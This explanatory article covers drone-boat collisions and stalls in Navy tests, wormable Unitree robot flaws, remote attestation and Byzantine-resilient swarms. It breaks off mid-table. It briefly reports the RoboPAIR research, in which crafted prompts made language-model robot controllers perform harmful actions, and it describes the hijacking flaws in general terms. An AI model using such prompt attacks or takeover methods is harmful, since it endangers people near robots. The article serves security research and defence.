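The Navy halted the exercise for a safety review and added procedures. According to Manson, the boats also received a physical button to block accidental commands of this kind and a prominent display of their current mode, and the rival companies began sharing safety lessons. These changes address boats that start when they should not. The published accounts describe no fix specific to the July collision, which began when a boat stopped.

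### How boats share their state

A display on the hull helps a nearby captain, but another robot usually needs the same information by radio. Each boat in a group can regularly report its location, speed and heading, along with the time they were measured. It can also send a heartbeat, a short signal at fixed intervals that shows it is working. If a boat is silent for longer than a set time, the receivers treat the silence as a fault.

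CBS News' *U.S. uses sea drones in combat for first time* gives the Corsair's top speed as 35 knots, or about 18 metres a second. At that speed, a boat's position report is off by about 90 metres after five seconds, which is more than the 80-metre gap that the L3Harris software was supposed to keep.

A receiver can correct for this by assuming that the other boat has kept its speed and heading. The correction works while the other boat keeps moving, but makes the error worse if that boat stalls. Suppose boat B is following boat A at 35 knots, 80 metres behind. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that A stops instantly after sending a report. Four seconds later, B's software still places A 80 metres ahead, but the true distance is 8 metres. B hits A about half a second after that, before a five-second time limit expires.

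A shorter limit gives an earlier warning but more false alarms. For example, 24 boats might each send one heartbeat a second while poor reception randomly blocks a tenth of the signals.

| Missed heartbeats before the alarm | Distance B travels in that time at 35 knots | False alarms per hour in the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54 metres | about 78 |
| 4 | 72 metres | about 8 |
| 5 | 90 metres | about 0.8 |

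B then needs another 54 metres to stop if it can slow by 3 metres per second every second, so with the five-second limit it would have to follow at least 144 metres behind A. In practice, missing signals tend to come in clusters, for example when a wave blocks an antenna or a network is overloaded. According to a Navy report on an April 2025 test, quoted in Futurism's *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing*, relying on the satellite internet service Starlink "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". Sending heartbeats more often over such a link could make the link less reliable.

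A heartbeat can also arrive on time from a boat that isn't working. It shows only that the program sending it is running, and that program may be on a different computer from the one controlling the engine. The boat's messages would be more useful if they included both the speed its software has ordered and its actual speed. If A reports an order for 20 knots and an actual speed of zero, B can recognise a stall from a single message. This assumes that A reports honestly, which a hostile member of a group would not.

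Messages between different makers' boats are harder to get right. One company may use "idle" for a boat that is ready to move and another for a boat that has shut down after a fault. If two boats' clocks differ by two seconds, a report can seem two seconds newer than it is, and a boat at 35 knots travels 36 metres in that time. Even within a single GARC, BlackSea built the boat and either L3Harris or Anduril, another defence company, supplied the autonomy software. News of a dead engine would have to pass from the hull's controller to the autonomy software, then by radio to the other boat's software, and finally to that boat's steering. Each company could test its own part and still miss a fault in how the parts communicate. Nobody has said publicly that any of these faults caused the July collision.

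A boat's radar or camera could let it avoid a stalled boat without receiving a message. The GARC can follow a target by radar, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). But a small hull low in the water is hard to detect among waves, and detecting it helps only if the software then changes the boat's course in time.

In 2026, some systems from different makers did exchange data successfully. *Ultra Maritime, Anduril Track UUV Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (Naval News) describes a Navy exercise in which Ultra Maritime's sensors detected underwater drones and Anduril's software passed the drones' tracks to the Navy's control system without a person relaying them. This is the companies' own account, and the task was to alert operators, not to keep fast boats apart. *Navy successfully tests new autonomous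 aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the Navy also tested an information-sharing system with autonomous aircraft in September.

### When stopping makes things worse

Designers commonly make a robot stop when it loses its radio link or detects a fault. This works well for a wheeled robot in an empty yard, but a boat that stops its engine drifts with the wind and current, and other vessels have to avoid it.

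In May 2025 the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when boats running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software, rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) revealed the incident, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes its account. The idle boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews towed them ashore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that over a dozen boats idled. Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software configuration immediately.

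The Navy said the exercise was handled safely. Anduril replied that the failures in recent articles were a small part of the thousands of tests it runs each year, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. Frequent test failures are acceptable if they reveal faults early, but that does not resolve the sailors' complaint that the company's representatives had misguided the military. Idling kept the boats from running out of control, but people then had to tow them in the dark. The accident in Channel Islands Harbor a month later showed that towing such boats can also be dangerous.

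The failure of a shared link can stop a whole group at once. During a Navy test in August 2025, a global Starlink outage left two dozen unmanned boats adrift off California for almost an hour, according to Reuters' *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (2026). Boats that have all stopped because of a common-cause fault like this can only drift into one another slowly. The July collision was more violent because one boat had stopped while another was still going fast. Stopping protects a group only if the other boats also stop or know which one has stopped, and a boat that stops because its radio has failed cannot send them that information.

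A boat that has lost only its link could slow down and leave the group along a route set before launch. A boat with a dead engine cannot do this, so the others have to make room for it. They could all slow down and spread out whenever one of them falls silent, whatever the reason. But with 78 false alarms an hour, the group would make little progress, and an enemy with a jammer could delay it for as long as the jamming lasted.

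Someone also has to recover the boats that stop. CHIRP, a British confidential safety reporting programme, points out that state-funded rescue services do not have to recover unmanned vessels under a recent International Maritime Organization decision. Damaged boats may have moving parts or live electrical systems, and CHIRP wants it to be clear who is responsible for deploying and recovering unmanned vessels.

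### Armed boats in 2026

Manson writes that the leaders of Replicator, the Pentagon programme behind the June 2025 test, were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an unmanned boat. In July 2026, the United States used sea drones in combat for the first time when three Corsairs struck a maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base and exploded. On 17 July, a Navy unit drove a GARC with an explosive warhead into the decommissioned USS Peleliu off Hawaii while a second GARC filmed the strike, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026).

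EIN Presswire's *USVDIV-32 conducts a live-fire exercise at RIMPAC 2026* (2026) describes operators on Kauai taking control of an armed boat, identifying a target ship and attacking it. The exercise therefore tested remote control, not whether armed boats can coordinate by themselves. A closer test of coordination took place in the Philippines, where a swarm of autonomous boats assigned to observe and report spread out to screen an Army ship as it approached a port (Department of War's *USV Swarm Demonstrates Maritime Security Capabilities During Exercise Salaknib 26*).

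None of these accounts mentions a collision, but none gives the number of runs or faults, so they don't show whether coordination has improved since 2025. The Navy is nevertheless buying more boats. It gave Saronic a $392 million production contract for the Corsair in December 2025 (Anadolu's *US sea drones enter combat*), and it expects to have thousands of small unmanned boats and aircraft by 2030 (Military Times' *US Army tests autonomous boats during Philippine exercise*, 2026).

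If the boats in the July 2025 collision had carried live warheads, the impact might have set one off. Designers can keep a warhead unarmed until the boat nears its target, but other boats and towing crews then also need a way to check whether it is armed.

A boat with a gun can still fire after its engine stops, so its designers need a separate rule for what the gun does after a fault. If the gun locks whenever the boat loses its link, an enemy can disarm the whole fleet by jamming the links. If the gun stays ready, a crew sent to tow the boat has to approach a loaded weapon controlled by faulty software. The lock also has to withstand mistakes. In June 2025, one mistaken message from the dock released the lock on autonomous mode, and a weapon lock that worked the same way would be just as vulnerable to a mistake.

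An armed boat might also shoot at a friendly boat that is about to hit it. At Bandar Abbas the Corsairs sped straight at their target and exploded on reaching it. To the sensors of a stalled patrol boat, a friendly boat on a collision course at 35 knots would look much the same, and from 80 metres away it would arrive in about four and a half seconds. If the stalled boat has lost all electrical power, the approaching boat could also mistake it for an enemy, because it would be a silent contact in an unexpected place and could not answer a challenge.

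## Commercial robots that could infect one another

An attacker could take over one robot and use it to take over others, deliberately endangering a group as the stalled boat did by accident. Security researchers described this danger in September 2025 and again in August 2026, both times in robots from Unitree, a Chinese company that makes four-legged and humanoid machines. They called the flaws "wormable", after the computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help.

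No account of the two disclosures mentions a weapon on any of the robots tested. The flaws matter for armed robots because an infected robot would still have the keys, transponder and markings that identify it.

### UniPwn, September 2025

On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, a set of flaws that gave an attacker within Bluetooth range complete control of a robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* lists the affected models as the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. The research group AHA!'s vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), also credits Konstantin Severov.

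The weakness was in the wireless connection that owners use to set up a robot. Unitree had protected it with the same secrets across the product line, so anyone who learned them from one robot could use them on the others. The robots also hardly checked who was connecting. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, states that all Unitree models run firmware (built-in software) derived from the same code. One flaw could therefore affect both a robot dog and a humanoid.

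The researchers first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025. According to AHA!, the company indicated on 20 July that a fix might take years, and it stopped responding that month. On 29 September, after the flaws had become public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. On 7 October AHA! confirmed that recent updates did not fix the flaw it had recorded.

Makris warned that infected robots could give an attacker "an army of robots", but the demonstration he described to IEEE Spectrum only restarted one robot. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* reports that later that year, at the GEEKCon security event in Shanghai, a compromised robot used short-range wireless signals to infect another that was offline. Keeping robots off the internet is therefore not enough to stop them from infecting one another.

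*Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes a demonstration by the Chinese security firm Darknavy. A Unitree humanoid stopped responding to its controller after about a minute, then rushed at a reporter on the hacker's command, swinging its fist.

### UniBLEed, August 2026

On 27 August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, which describes two separate ways to take full control of a G1 EDU, a version of Unitree's G1 humanoid that the company lists as a distinct model. According to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), he reproduced the flaws on four robots and listed firmware versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2 as affected. Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026) refers to "any G1" within Bluetooth range, which is probably too broad, because The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1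 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that nobody had confirmed the flaws in other Unitree models.

This time an attacker needed the particular robot's key, which is safer than one secret for a whole product line. But Unitree's online service did not check whether the person requesting a key owned the robot, so it could give the key to a stranger. Separate credentials also gave little protection to Shark's robot vacuum cleaners. Each had its own digital certificate, but the permissions were so broad that an attacker could use one vacuum's certificate to command others, as Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) explains.

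Unitree responded much better than it had in 2025. It added the missing ownership check in July 2026, about two months after Laflamme's report, and paid him a reward. Laflamme called the collaboration close to ideal. The company had set up a security department in the second half of 2025, which may partly explain the improvement.

| | UniPwn | UniBLEed |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 20 September 2025 | 27 August 2026 |
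| Found by | Makris, Finisterre and Severov | Laflamme |
| Models | Go2, B2, G1 and H1 | G1 EDU |
| General weakness | Secrets shared across the product line; almost no check on who connects | Weak checks on who may obtain a robot's key and connect |
| Maker's response | Stopped replying in July 2025; promised fixes after publication | Worked with the researcher and paid a reward |
| Fix | Not in the updates available on 7 October 2025 | Online service corrected in July 2026; firmware of 1 September reportedly blocks the attack |

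The July correction did not cancel keys that someone might already have obtained. At the end of August, The Hacker News could not identify a firmware version that fixed the robot itself. In December, Modern Robotics reported that, according to Laflamme, Unitree had released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. He said this version reportedly blocks the attack, but he had not checked this himself.

A patch also may not clean a robot that is already infected. Makris pointed out that an attacker could stop new firmware from installing without the owner knowing. The update process can also give attackers access. *CVE-2026-1442*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw that could lead Unitree robots to accept altered firmware as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect all the company's models on sale in February 2026.

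### How far an infection could spread

Laflamme tested the spread of UniBLEed on two robots in one room, so he could test whether one robot infects another, but not whether the second then infects a third, or what happens when dozens of robots try to infect others at once. A correction to the online service has since stopped his exact procedure from working.

No spread between robots is known outside a laboratory or a staged demonstration. Rescana's *Critical active exploitation alert Unitree G1 EDU humanoid robot vulnerabilities* attributes all known use of the flaws to independent researchers, although its title suggests real attacks. The December account by Modern Robotics still mentions only the two-robot test.

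TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* gives reasons to doubt that a laboratory result would lead to a large outbreak. Robots run different firmware, stand far apart and get patches at different times. On average, each infected robot infects c × v × s others, where c is the number of robots that come within range before someone cleans it, v is the share of them that are vulnerable, and s is the chance that an attempt on a vulnerable robot succeeds. With five robots in range, 30 percent of them vulnerable and a success rate of one half, the result is 0.75, and the outbreak dies out. If all five are vulnerable, the result is 2.5, and the third round alone produces about 16 new infections in a large fleet.

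The infection stops growing when v is below 1 / (c × s), which is 40 percent in this example. If the robots share a charging station and each comes within range of 20 others, the limit falls to 10 percent. A worm would spread far more easily in a depot whose patrol robots all run the same firmware and park side by side than among G1s scattered across universities.

Slow repairs would keep v high. Modern Robotics reports that the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, found confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127 of 255 publicly disclosed flaws in robots (about 50 percent), compared with 90 percent for AI software. Some of the other 128 may have undocumented fixes.

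### Use by police and armed forces

Nottinghamshire police in Britain were testing a Go2 when UniPwn became public. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that the researchers had tried to warn the force beforehand but got no answer. AHA! mentions hostage situations and bomb disposal as reported uses of Unitree robots. A criminal near the scene could take over such a robot and, in AHA!'s scenario, walk it back towards other robots to infect them.

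A celebrity G1 known online as Edward Warchocki has also visited two sensitive places, Poland's parliament and the naval port at Świnoujście. Spider's Web's *Edward Warchocki to idealny szpieg. Luka pokazuje, jakie ryzyko stwarzają chińskie roboty* (2026) discusses these visits alongside separate flaws that Laflamme and another researcher had found in the Go2, but there is no evidence that anyone had compromised the G1.

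The clearest military example is the Vision 60, a four-legged robot made by Ghost Robotics. Armed forces and security teams use it, and the US Air Force ran one on a simulated route mission in April 2023. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) described one critical and two high-severity flaws in the robot. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) added three more in July 2026, with no fix reported. One could let an attacker on the local network cut off the operator and keep them from regaining control. INCIBE does not claim that an attack using these flaws could spread from robot to robot.

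None of these accounts mentions an armed robot, and several makers, including Unitree, have pledged not to arm their general-purpose machines. If an armed robot's main computer could fire its gun, an attacker with full control of that computer could fire it too. An attacker who controlled the robot's legs and cameras would not automatically control the gun if a separate computer operated the trigger and accepted commands only from an authenticated person.

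### An infected robot still answers as a friend

If a worm infects patrol robot B the night before B meets robot A at the depot gate, IFF and authentication still identify B as a friend, because its key, name and reply timing are all genuine. B can also keep sending regular heartbeats while misreporting its orders.

If ten of the depot's 50 robots are infected and all 50 reply equally often, one valid reply in five comes from an infected robot. A cannot tell from a reply whether its sender is infected. Under the earlier rule with a firing threshold of 80 percent, A should still hold its fire.

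Operators who know which robots are infected can cancel those robots' keys. If they know only that a worm is somewhere in the fleet, they may want to cancel all 50 keys, but then the 40 uninfected robots can no longer identify themselves to one another. An attacker might trick operators into doing this with a false report of an infection. Cancelling keys is therefore safe only if the robots first lock their weapons, or at least stop treating any robot that fails to identify itself as an enemy.

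### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation is the usual proposal for detecting a compromised device that still has valid keys. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (Frolikov, Prapty and Kim, 2025) describes the basic exchange between a trusted verifier and the device it is testing. At the gate, A could be the verifier and B the device.

1. A sends B a challenge N, a number that it has not used before.
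2. A protected part of B reads B's program memory M and computes a tag t = MAC(K, N, M). A MAC, or message authentication code, is a short value that only a holder of the secret key K can compute.
3. A computes the same tag from N and a stored copy of the approved software, then compares the two. If they match, B's program memory held the approved software when B measured it.

As in IFF, the new number prevents an old answer from being reused. B must also keep malware from reading K. Otherwise, the malware could keep a clean copy of the software and compute the correct tag from that copy.

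A message authentication code (MAC) suits a depot where one trusted control room checks every robot. If the robots check one another, robot A needs robot B's secret key, and an attacker who takes over A can then forge B's answers. Digital signatures avoid this but take more computing power, which matters for small devices.

Many computers carry a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), that can store such measurements. *ESAU* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the TPM's registers work. Only a reset clears a register. Software can only extend it, which replaces the old value with H(old value, new measurement), where H is a hash function that nobody can practically reverse. If the computer measures each program before running it, malware that starts later cannot restore the value that a clean start would have produced.

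Checks also take time. According to Frolikov and colleagues, a small processor running at 8 megahertz needs about 450 milliseconds to compute a tag over 4 kilobytes of memory. At the same rate, 64 kilobytes would take about seven seconds. A design called RATA avoids most of this work. Its hardware keeps a 32-byte record of when the program memory last changed, which no software can alter, and the device attests only that record.

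Attestation, a check of the sender's software, would probably not have stopped the Unitree infections, because the robots accepted harmful input over their setup connection. It would have helped only if the robots had refused all input until the sender passed. If the check comes after the input is accepted, only patches and stricter rules about who may connect can prevent infection.

### From one robot to a group

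If a control room checks 1,000 devices separately and their answers travel through other devices, those nearest the control room have to relay hundreds of answers. SEDA, proposed in 2015 as the first attestation scheme for swarms, arranges the devices in a tree. Each device checks those below it, combines their results with its own and passes a single answer upwards, so the control room receives one combined answer. If each device has two others below it, a tree of about 1,000 devices needs ten levels.

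This saves traffic, but malware on a device near the top can drop or alter requests and answers. ESDRA, a later scheme that Hsu and colleagues describe, has several neighbours check each device and weighs their reports by how trustworthy each neighbour has been. Drones are harder to check because their neighbours keep changing. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) covers a protocol in which each drone first checks its own software against a known good configuration, and another, PADS, for swarms whose connections change constantly.

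Frolikov and colleagues built a system, TRAIN, that makes all devices start their measurements at nearly the same moment. Devices with clocks start at an agreed time, and those without calculate how long to wait from their depth in the network. A protected part of each device handles the attestation messages, so malware on that device cannot block them. The prototype ran on a very simple processor, and the design is for devices with about 64 kilobytes of memory or less. Such a device is far too small to be a robot's main computer, but it might be enough for a controller that only locks a gun.

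ESAU combines attestation with key exchange. Each device's TPM releases a secret only if its registers match the values they held when the owner stored it, and the device needs this secret to compute its next communication key. If an armed fleet protected its IFF keys this way, an infected robot could lose the ability to answer as a friend. Other robots would get no reply from it, but could not tell from the silence that it was infected. An uninfected robot that had just received an update would also stop answering until someone stored its key again under the new values. Malware that struck after the TPM had released the secret might still find the key in memory.

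ESAU also keeps the owner in control when a commercial online service manages the devices. Many schemes rely on a trustworthy verifier, but an administrator or someone using a stolen account could misuse that role. Trusting the verifier is even less safe when two robots are at a gate with no link to the control room, because the robot doing the verifying may be the infected one.

### What attestation can miss

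Even a correct answer describes the robot's software only at the moment of measurement. Malware can infect a robot, act, restore the original software and erase itself before the next check. If checks come at random times, once an hour on average, there is about an 8 percent chance of a check during an infection that lasts five minutes. If they come at fixed times, an attacker who knows the schedule can time the malware to avoid them altogether. RATA's record would show that someone had changed the software, even after the malware had restored it.

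Checking a group one robot at a time creates another gap. If 20 robots take three seconds each, the last check starts 57 seconds after the first. In between, a worm could copy itself from the last robot to the first and then erase itself from the last. All 20 would pass, although at least one was infected at every moment. TRAIN nearly closes this gap, but it assumes that the verifier can always reach every device and that the paths between them do not change during the check. It does not address jamming, which would be likely around armed robots.

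Physical tampering is also outside TRAIN's scope. Someone who captures a robot can connect equipment to its circuits and perhaps extract its key. DARPA, an attestation scheme (not the Pentagon research agency), relies on such work taking time. Robots exchange heartbeats, and if one stays silent for too long, its neighbours report it. But an enemy who jams the whole group while opening up one robot silences them all, so the missing heartbeats don't reveal which one was captured.

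A more basic limit of attestation is that approved software can be unsafe. A G1 EDU running unaltered firmware 1.5.2 would have matched the maker's reference value and still contained the flaws that Laflamme found. Attestation is better at catching the altered updates described in the US government's database entry, provided the verifier gets its reference value from a source that the attacker cannot change.

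Some attacks make a device run pieces of its own code in the wrong order. The stored program is unchanged, so its measurement still matches the expected value. Hsu and colleagues discuss a defence in which hardware logs the program's function calls, but this requires a dedicated procedure to record what the program executes.

Robots that take instructions in ordinary language can misbehave without any software fault. TechRadar reports that researchers in a project called RoboPAIR used carefully worded prompts to make robot controllers, including one for the Go2, carry out harmful actions. A check of the program memory could give the same correct result before and after such a prompt. Detecting the change would require evidence of what the robot was doing, which other robots might detect before its operator did.

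## Laboratory swarms that try to expel hostile members

When robots detect a misbehaving peer, they have to agree on which one it is, even though that robot can send them false messages. Computer scientists call this problem Byzantine agreement, and Byzantine robots take their name from it. Three studies published between 2020 and 2026 tested swarms that try to identify and exclude such robots. None of the robots carried weapons, and most of the tests were simulations. The swarms excluded a robot by ignoring its messages or removing it from the group, whereas an armed fleet might shoot it.

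### How many liars a group can tolerate

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gives the classical limit on how many hostile members a group can tolerate. It describes generals camped around a city who can communicate only by messenger and must agree on one plan, although some are traitors. With unsigned messages, n members can agree despite f hostile ones only if n is at least 3f + 1. Ten robots can therefore tolerate three hostile members, but nine can tolerate only two.

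The smallest group in which honest robots cannot be guaranteed to agree has three robots, one of them hostile. Suppose robot A tells robots B and C whether to fire at a vehicle. B hears "fire" from A, but C tells B that A said "hold". B cannot tell whether C misreported the order or A gave two different orders, because it receives the same messages in both cases. Since A may be honest, B has to obey it and fire. By the same reasoning, C has to hold whenever A tells it to hold. A hostile A can therefore make one honest robot fire while the other holds by sending them different orders.

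Three computers cannot cope with one hostile computer among them, and larger groups have the same problem. If nine robots could cope with three hostile members, three computers could each simulate three of those robots and so cope with one hostile computer.

Adding a fourth robot, D, makes agreement possible. A sends its order to B, C and D, and each of them tells the other two what it received. Each then follows the majority of the three versions it has. If D lies, B and C still each have two true copies and one false one. If A lies, sending "fire" to B and "hold" to C and D, all three end up with one "fire" and two "hold" messages, so they all hold.

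This exchange takes nine messages. With ten robots, three of them hostile, the method needs two more rounds of relaying and 3,609 messages to distribute one robot's order, or 36,090 messages if all ten robots report what they see. Lamport and colleagues showed that more than two-thirds of the generals must still be loyal even if they only need rough agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of one another.

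Honest robots can all reach the same decision and still be wrong. Suppose ten robots vote on whether a vehicle is an enemy, and the seven honest ones split four to three in favour of "friend". If the three hostile robots vote "enemy", the result is six to four for "enemy", and every honest robot accepts it after counting the votes correctly. Lamport and colleagues accepted this weakness because neither plan can be called bad when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided. That is reasonable for a choice between attack and retreat, but when robots vote on whether a vehicle belongs to the fleet, one answer is wrong even if the vote is close.

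### Signed messages and changing links

Unforgeable signatures remove the limit on the number of traitors. In the three-robot example, C can no longer invent an order from A because it lacks A's key. If A signs both "fire" and "hold", B and C can compare the two orders, conclude that A is hostile and fall back on an agreed default, such as holding fire.

A vote on what the robots have seen still needs enough honest voters, because a hostile robot can sign a false report with its own key. A robot infected through flaws like those in Unitree's machines could do the same.

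Movement causes a different problem. The method for unsigned messages assumes that every message arrives, that the receiver knows who sent it and that the receiver can detect a missing one. A robot that drives behind a building breaks the first assumption, and its peers cannot tell whether it is out of range or deliberately silent. Other robots can relay its reports, but this takes time, and the position in a late report may be out of date, as with the drone boats.

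For this reason, designers of moving swarms often use a simpler method called W-MSR. Each robot repeatedly averages a number, such as the estimated position of a target, with the numbers its neighbours send. Before averaging, it discards the F highest and F lowest values, where F is the number of hostile robots the designers want to tolerate. Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* that each robot then needs at least 2F + 1 neighbours. In a swarm of ten with three hostile members, every robot would have to stay in contact with seven of the other nine. The designers also have to choose F before they know how many robots are hostile.

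### Pooling uncertain observations

A limit expressed as a share of the members is useful only if the robots know how many members there are. The invented members in a Sybil attack make a group seem larger and safer than it is. *Crowd Vetting* (Mallmann-Trenn, Cavorsi and Gil, 2020) gives an example with 12 real robots and two invented ones. Using W-MSR, the group of 14 seems well enough connected to withstand one hostile robot, but the 12 real robots cannot withstand any.

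Their defence uses the radio signal. If one transmitter sends messages in the names of five robots, all five sets come from the same place and reach a neighbour along the same paths. Earlier work by the same group showed how a robot can detect this by measuring the directions from which a signal arrives, for example while spinning on the spot. Each measurement gives a value from 0 (probably an invented sender) to 1 (probably a genuine one). The values are unreliable, but on average they fall on the correct side of the midpoint by at least a margin ε.

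The algorithm combines these values in three steps:

1. Every robot broadcasts r messages. A robot adds up the r values it has measured for each neighbour and provisionally trusts the neighbour if the total is at least r/2.
2. The robots send one another their lists of whom they trust.
3. To judge a neighbour, a robot consults the robots that it provisionally trusts and that can also hear that neighbour, then follows their majority.

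The first step depends heavily on the quality of the radio measurements. To judge one neighbour correctly with 95 percent probability, a robot working alone needs about 14 messages if ε is one third, but about 150 if ε is 0.1. These figures come from the bound r = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²), where r is the number of messages and δ is the allowed chance of error.

Pooling reduces the number of messages. If five trusted neighbours are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. In one calculated example, every robot could hear every other, ε was one third and the detectable hostile identities outnumbered the honest robots ten to one. With 10 honest robots, pooling cut the required rounds of messages from 22 to 10. The reduction was greater with 1,000 honest robots, from 43 to 6, because the majority of a larger group is less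 likely to be wrong.

Those figures are for a success rate of one half, meaning that at least one robot could still have an incorrect list in up to half of the attempts. More rounds reduce this risk but give an attacker more time.

The researchers tested what harm this delay could do by simulating 13 robots that followed a moving target. After ten seconds, an attacker took over three of them and made each pose as one additional, nonexistent robot. The six hostile identities exploited the other robots' collision-avoidance rule to push them slowly away from the target. The honest robots identified the nonexistent ones in time, steered around the three real attackers and kept following the target.

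A faster attack would have been harder to stop. With the target moving at 2 metres a second and the robots able to reach 4.5, the researchers' formula gives about 0.13 seconds as the shortest time in which an attack could break the pursuit. To stop an attack that fast, the robots would have to complete ten rounds of messages within that time.

A more serious gap for an armed fleet is that the method cannot detect a hostile robot that uses only its own name, because such a robot sends normal radio signals. Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues call this robot a hidden adversary. The method detects only robots that invent identities and the identities they invent. The honest robots can still identify the invented members if, among the robots that can hear both parties, honest ones outnumber hidden adversaries. If hidden adversaries are the majority there, no algorithm can do better than guess. The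 infected patrol robot B at the depot gate would be a hidden adversary, so its peers would keep trusting it.

The mathematics also assumes that measurements are independent. Two robots beside the same metal fence may receive similarly distorted signals and make the same mistake about a third robot. Treating their measurements as independent would then overstate the evidence.

### Blocking the accuser along with the accused

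A fleet with a single owner can prevent Sybil attacks more simply, by giving each robot its own key before deployment. Wardega and colleagues assume the owner has done this. Their hostile robots cannot invent new members or forge an honest robot's signature, but they know how the system works, can coordinate with one another, and can otherwise send any message or take any action.

The honest robots look for claims that cannot be true. In the main test the swarm follows a moving light, and each robot that sees it broadcasts its position. A robot accuses the sender of such a report in any of four situations:

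- The report has arrived faster than messages can travel through the network.
- The robot is close enough to the reported position that it should see the light, but it does not.
- The robot sees the light somewhere that the light could not have reached from the reported position.
- Two reports from the same sender would require the light to have moved too fast.

When one robot accuses another, it signs the accusation, and the other robots pass it on. A third robot may not be able to tell whether to trust the accuser or the accused. But the method assumes that honest robots never accuse each other, so at least one of the two must be hostile, and a robot that ignores both will ignore at least one hostile member.

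When there are many accusations, the robots have to choose which pairs to block. Each robot draws a graph with a line between every accuser and the robot it accused, then finds the largest set of lines in which no two share a robot. It blocks the robots at both ends of each of those lines. A hostile robot that falsely accuses five honest ones can get only one of them blocked through its own accusations, and it is blocked too. All honest robots follow the same procedure, so once they have received the same accusations, they arrive at the same blocklist.

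The procedure can also block honest members. In an example with seven robots, robots 1 and 6 are hostile and report the light in false positions. Robot 3 sees the real light and accuses both of them, while robots 0 and 5 travel to the false positions and find nothing there. The procedure pairs robot 3 with robot 6 and robot 0 with robot 1, and the swarm blocks all four. It then accepts reports only from robots 2, 4 and 5, though the honest robots it blocked, 0 and 3, still follow the light and relay messages from others.

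The largest simulation had 200 honest and 100 hostile robots. The honest robots blocked all the hostile ones within about 400 time steps and then followed the light almost without error. According to the study's theorem, a blocklist that covers all 100 hostile robots in this way also contains 100 honest ones, half of the honest swarm. The swarm could still follow the light because the method needs only one unblocked honest robot to see it.

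W-MSR did worse in the same simulation. When the researchers set F to 100, to match the number of attackers, the contact requirements were so strict that news of the light's movement could not spread. When they set F to 15, some robots followed the light, but the attackers never lost their influence.

The swarm blocks hostile robots only after they have begun to do damage. In a test of clock synchronisation with 100 honest and 45 hostile robots, the attackers could push honest clocks 1,000 time steps ahead until the swarm had blocked them, which took about 400 steps. In a test of position estimation with 120 honest and 50 hostile robots, errors initially came close to the attackers' 20-metre offset. Armed robots that used those positions to tell friend from foe could fire on their own side before the swarm had blocked all the attackers.

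The weakest part is the assumption that honest robots never make false accusations. If a parked truck hides the light from robot X, X may accuse robot Y of inventing a sighting. The swarm then blocks both, though both are honest, and this can happen even when the swarm contains no hostile robots. The researchers left such mistakes to future work. The guarantee of a common blocklist also fails if some honest robots can reach each other only through hostile ones. An honest robot may then miss an accusation and end up blocking different peers than another honest robot does.

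### Voting members out

A swarm needs a rule for deciding when an accusation leads to expulsion, and in the third study the robots vote. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes a swarm that is also open to newcomers, so nobody can list its members in advance. The robots store a blockchain, which is a shared record that many computers keep and that is very hard to alter afterwards. They form a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose rules run as a program on such a record, and the program counts their votes.

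The robots performed an unarmed task in which they drove around a floor of black and white tiles and estimated what share was white. The correct answer was 25 percent. Some hostile robots, which the researchers call naive, always reported zero. Others, called smart, reported a value 9 percentage points below the swarm's average. An earlier method accepted any value within 10 points of the average, so the smart robots could lower the estimate without being rejected.

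About every eight minutes, each robot examines its peers' recent estimates. It suspects collusion if three or more are almost identical, and otherwise looks for values unusually far from the average. If at least half of the swarm, and at least five robots, propose an expulsion, the program calls a vote. Each voter submits a list of suspects, and the program removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists and has at least five votes against it. Hostile robots also vote, and try to remove the honest robots whose estimates are closest to the average.

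A newcomer cannot vote until it has contributed α (alpha) valid estimates. The researchers compared α = 1, which gives newcomers a vote almost immediately, with α = 10. They ran three simulated experiments, each starting with 12 robots and lasting an hour, and repeated every setting ten times.

| Experiment | Hostile robots at the start | Newcomers | Result with α = 1 | Result with α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
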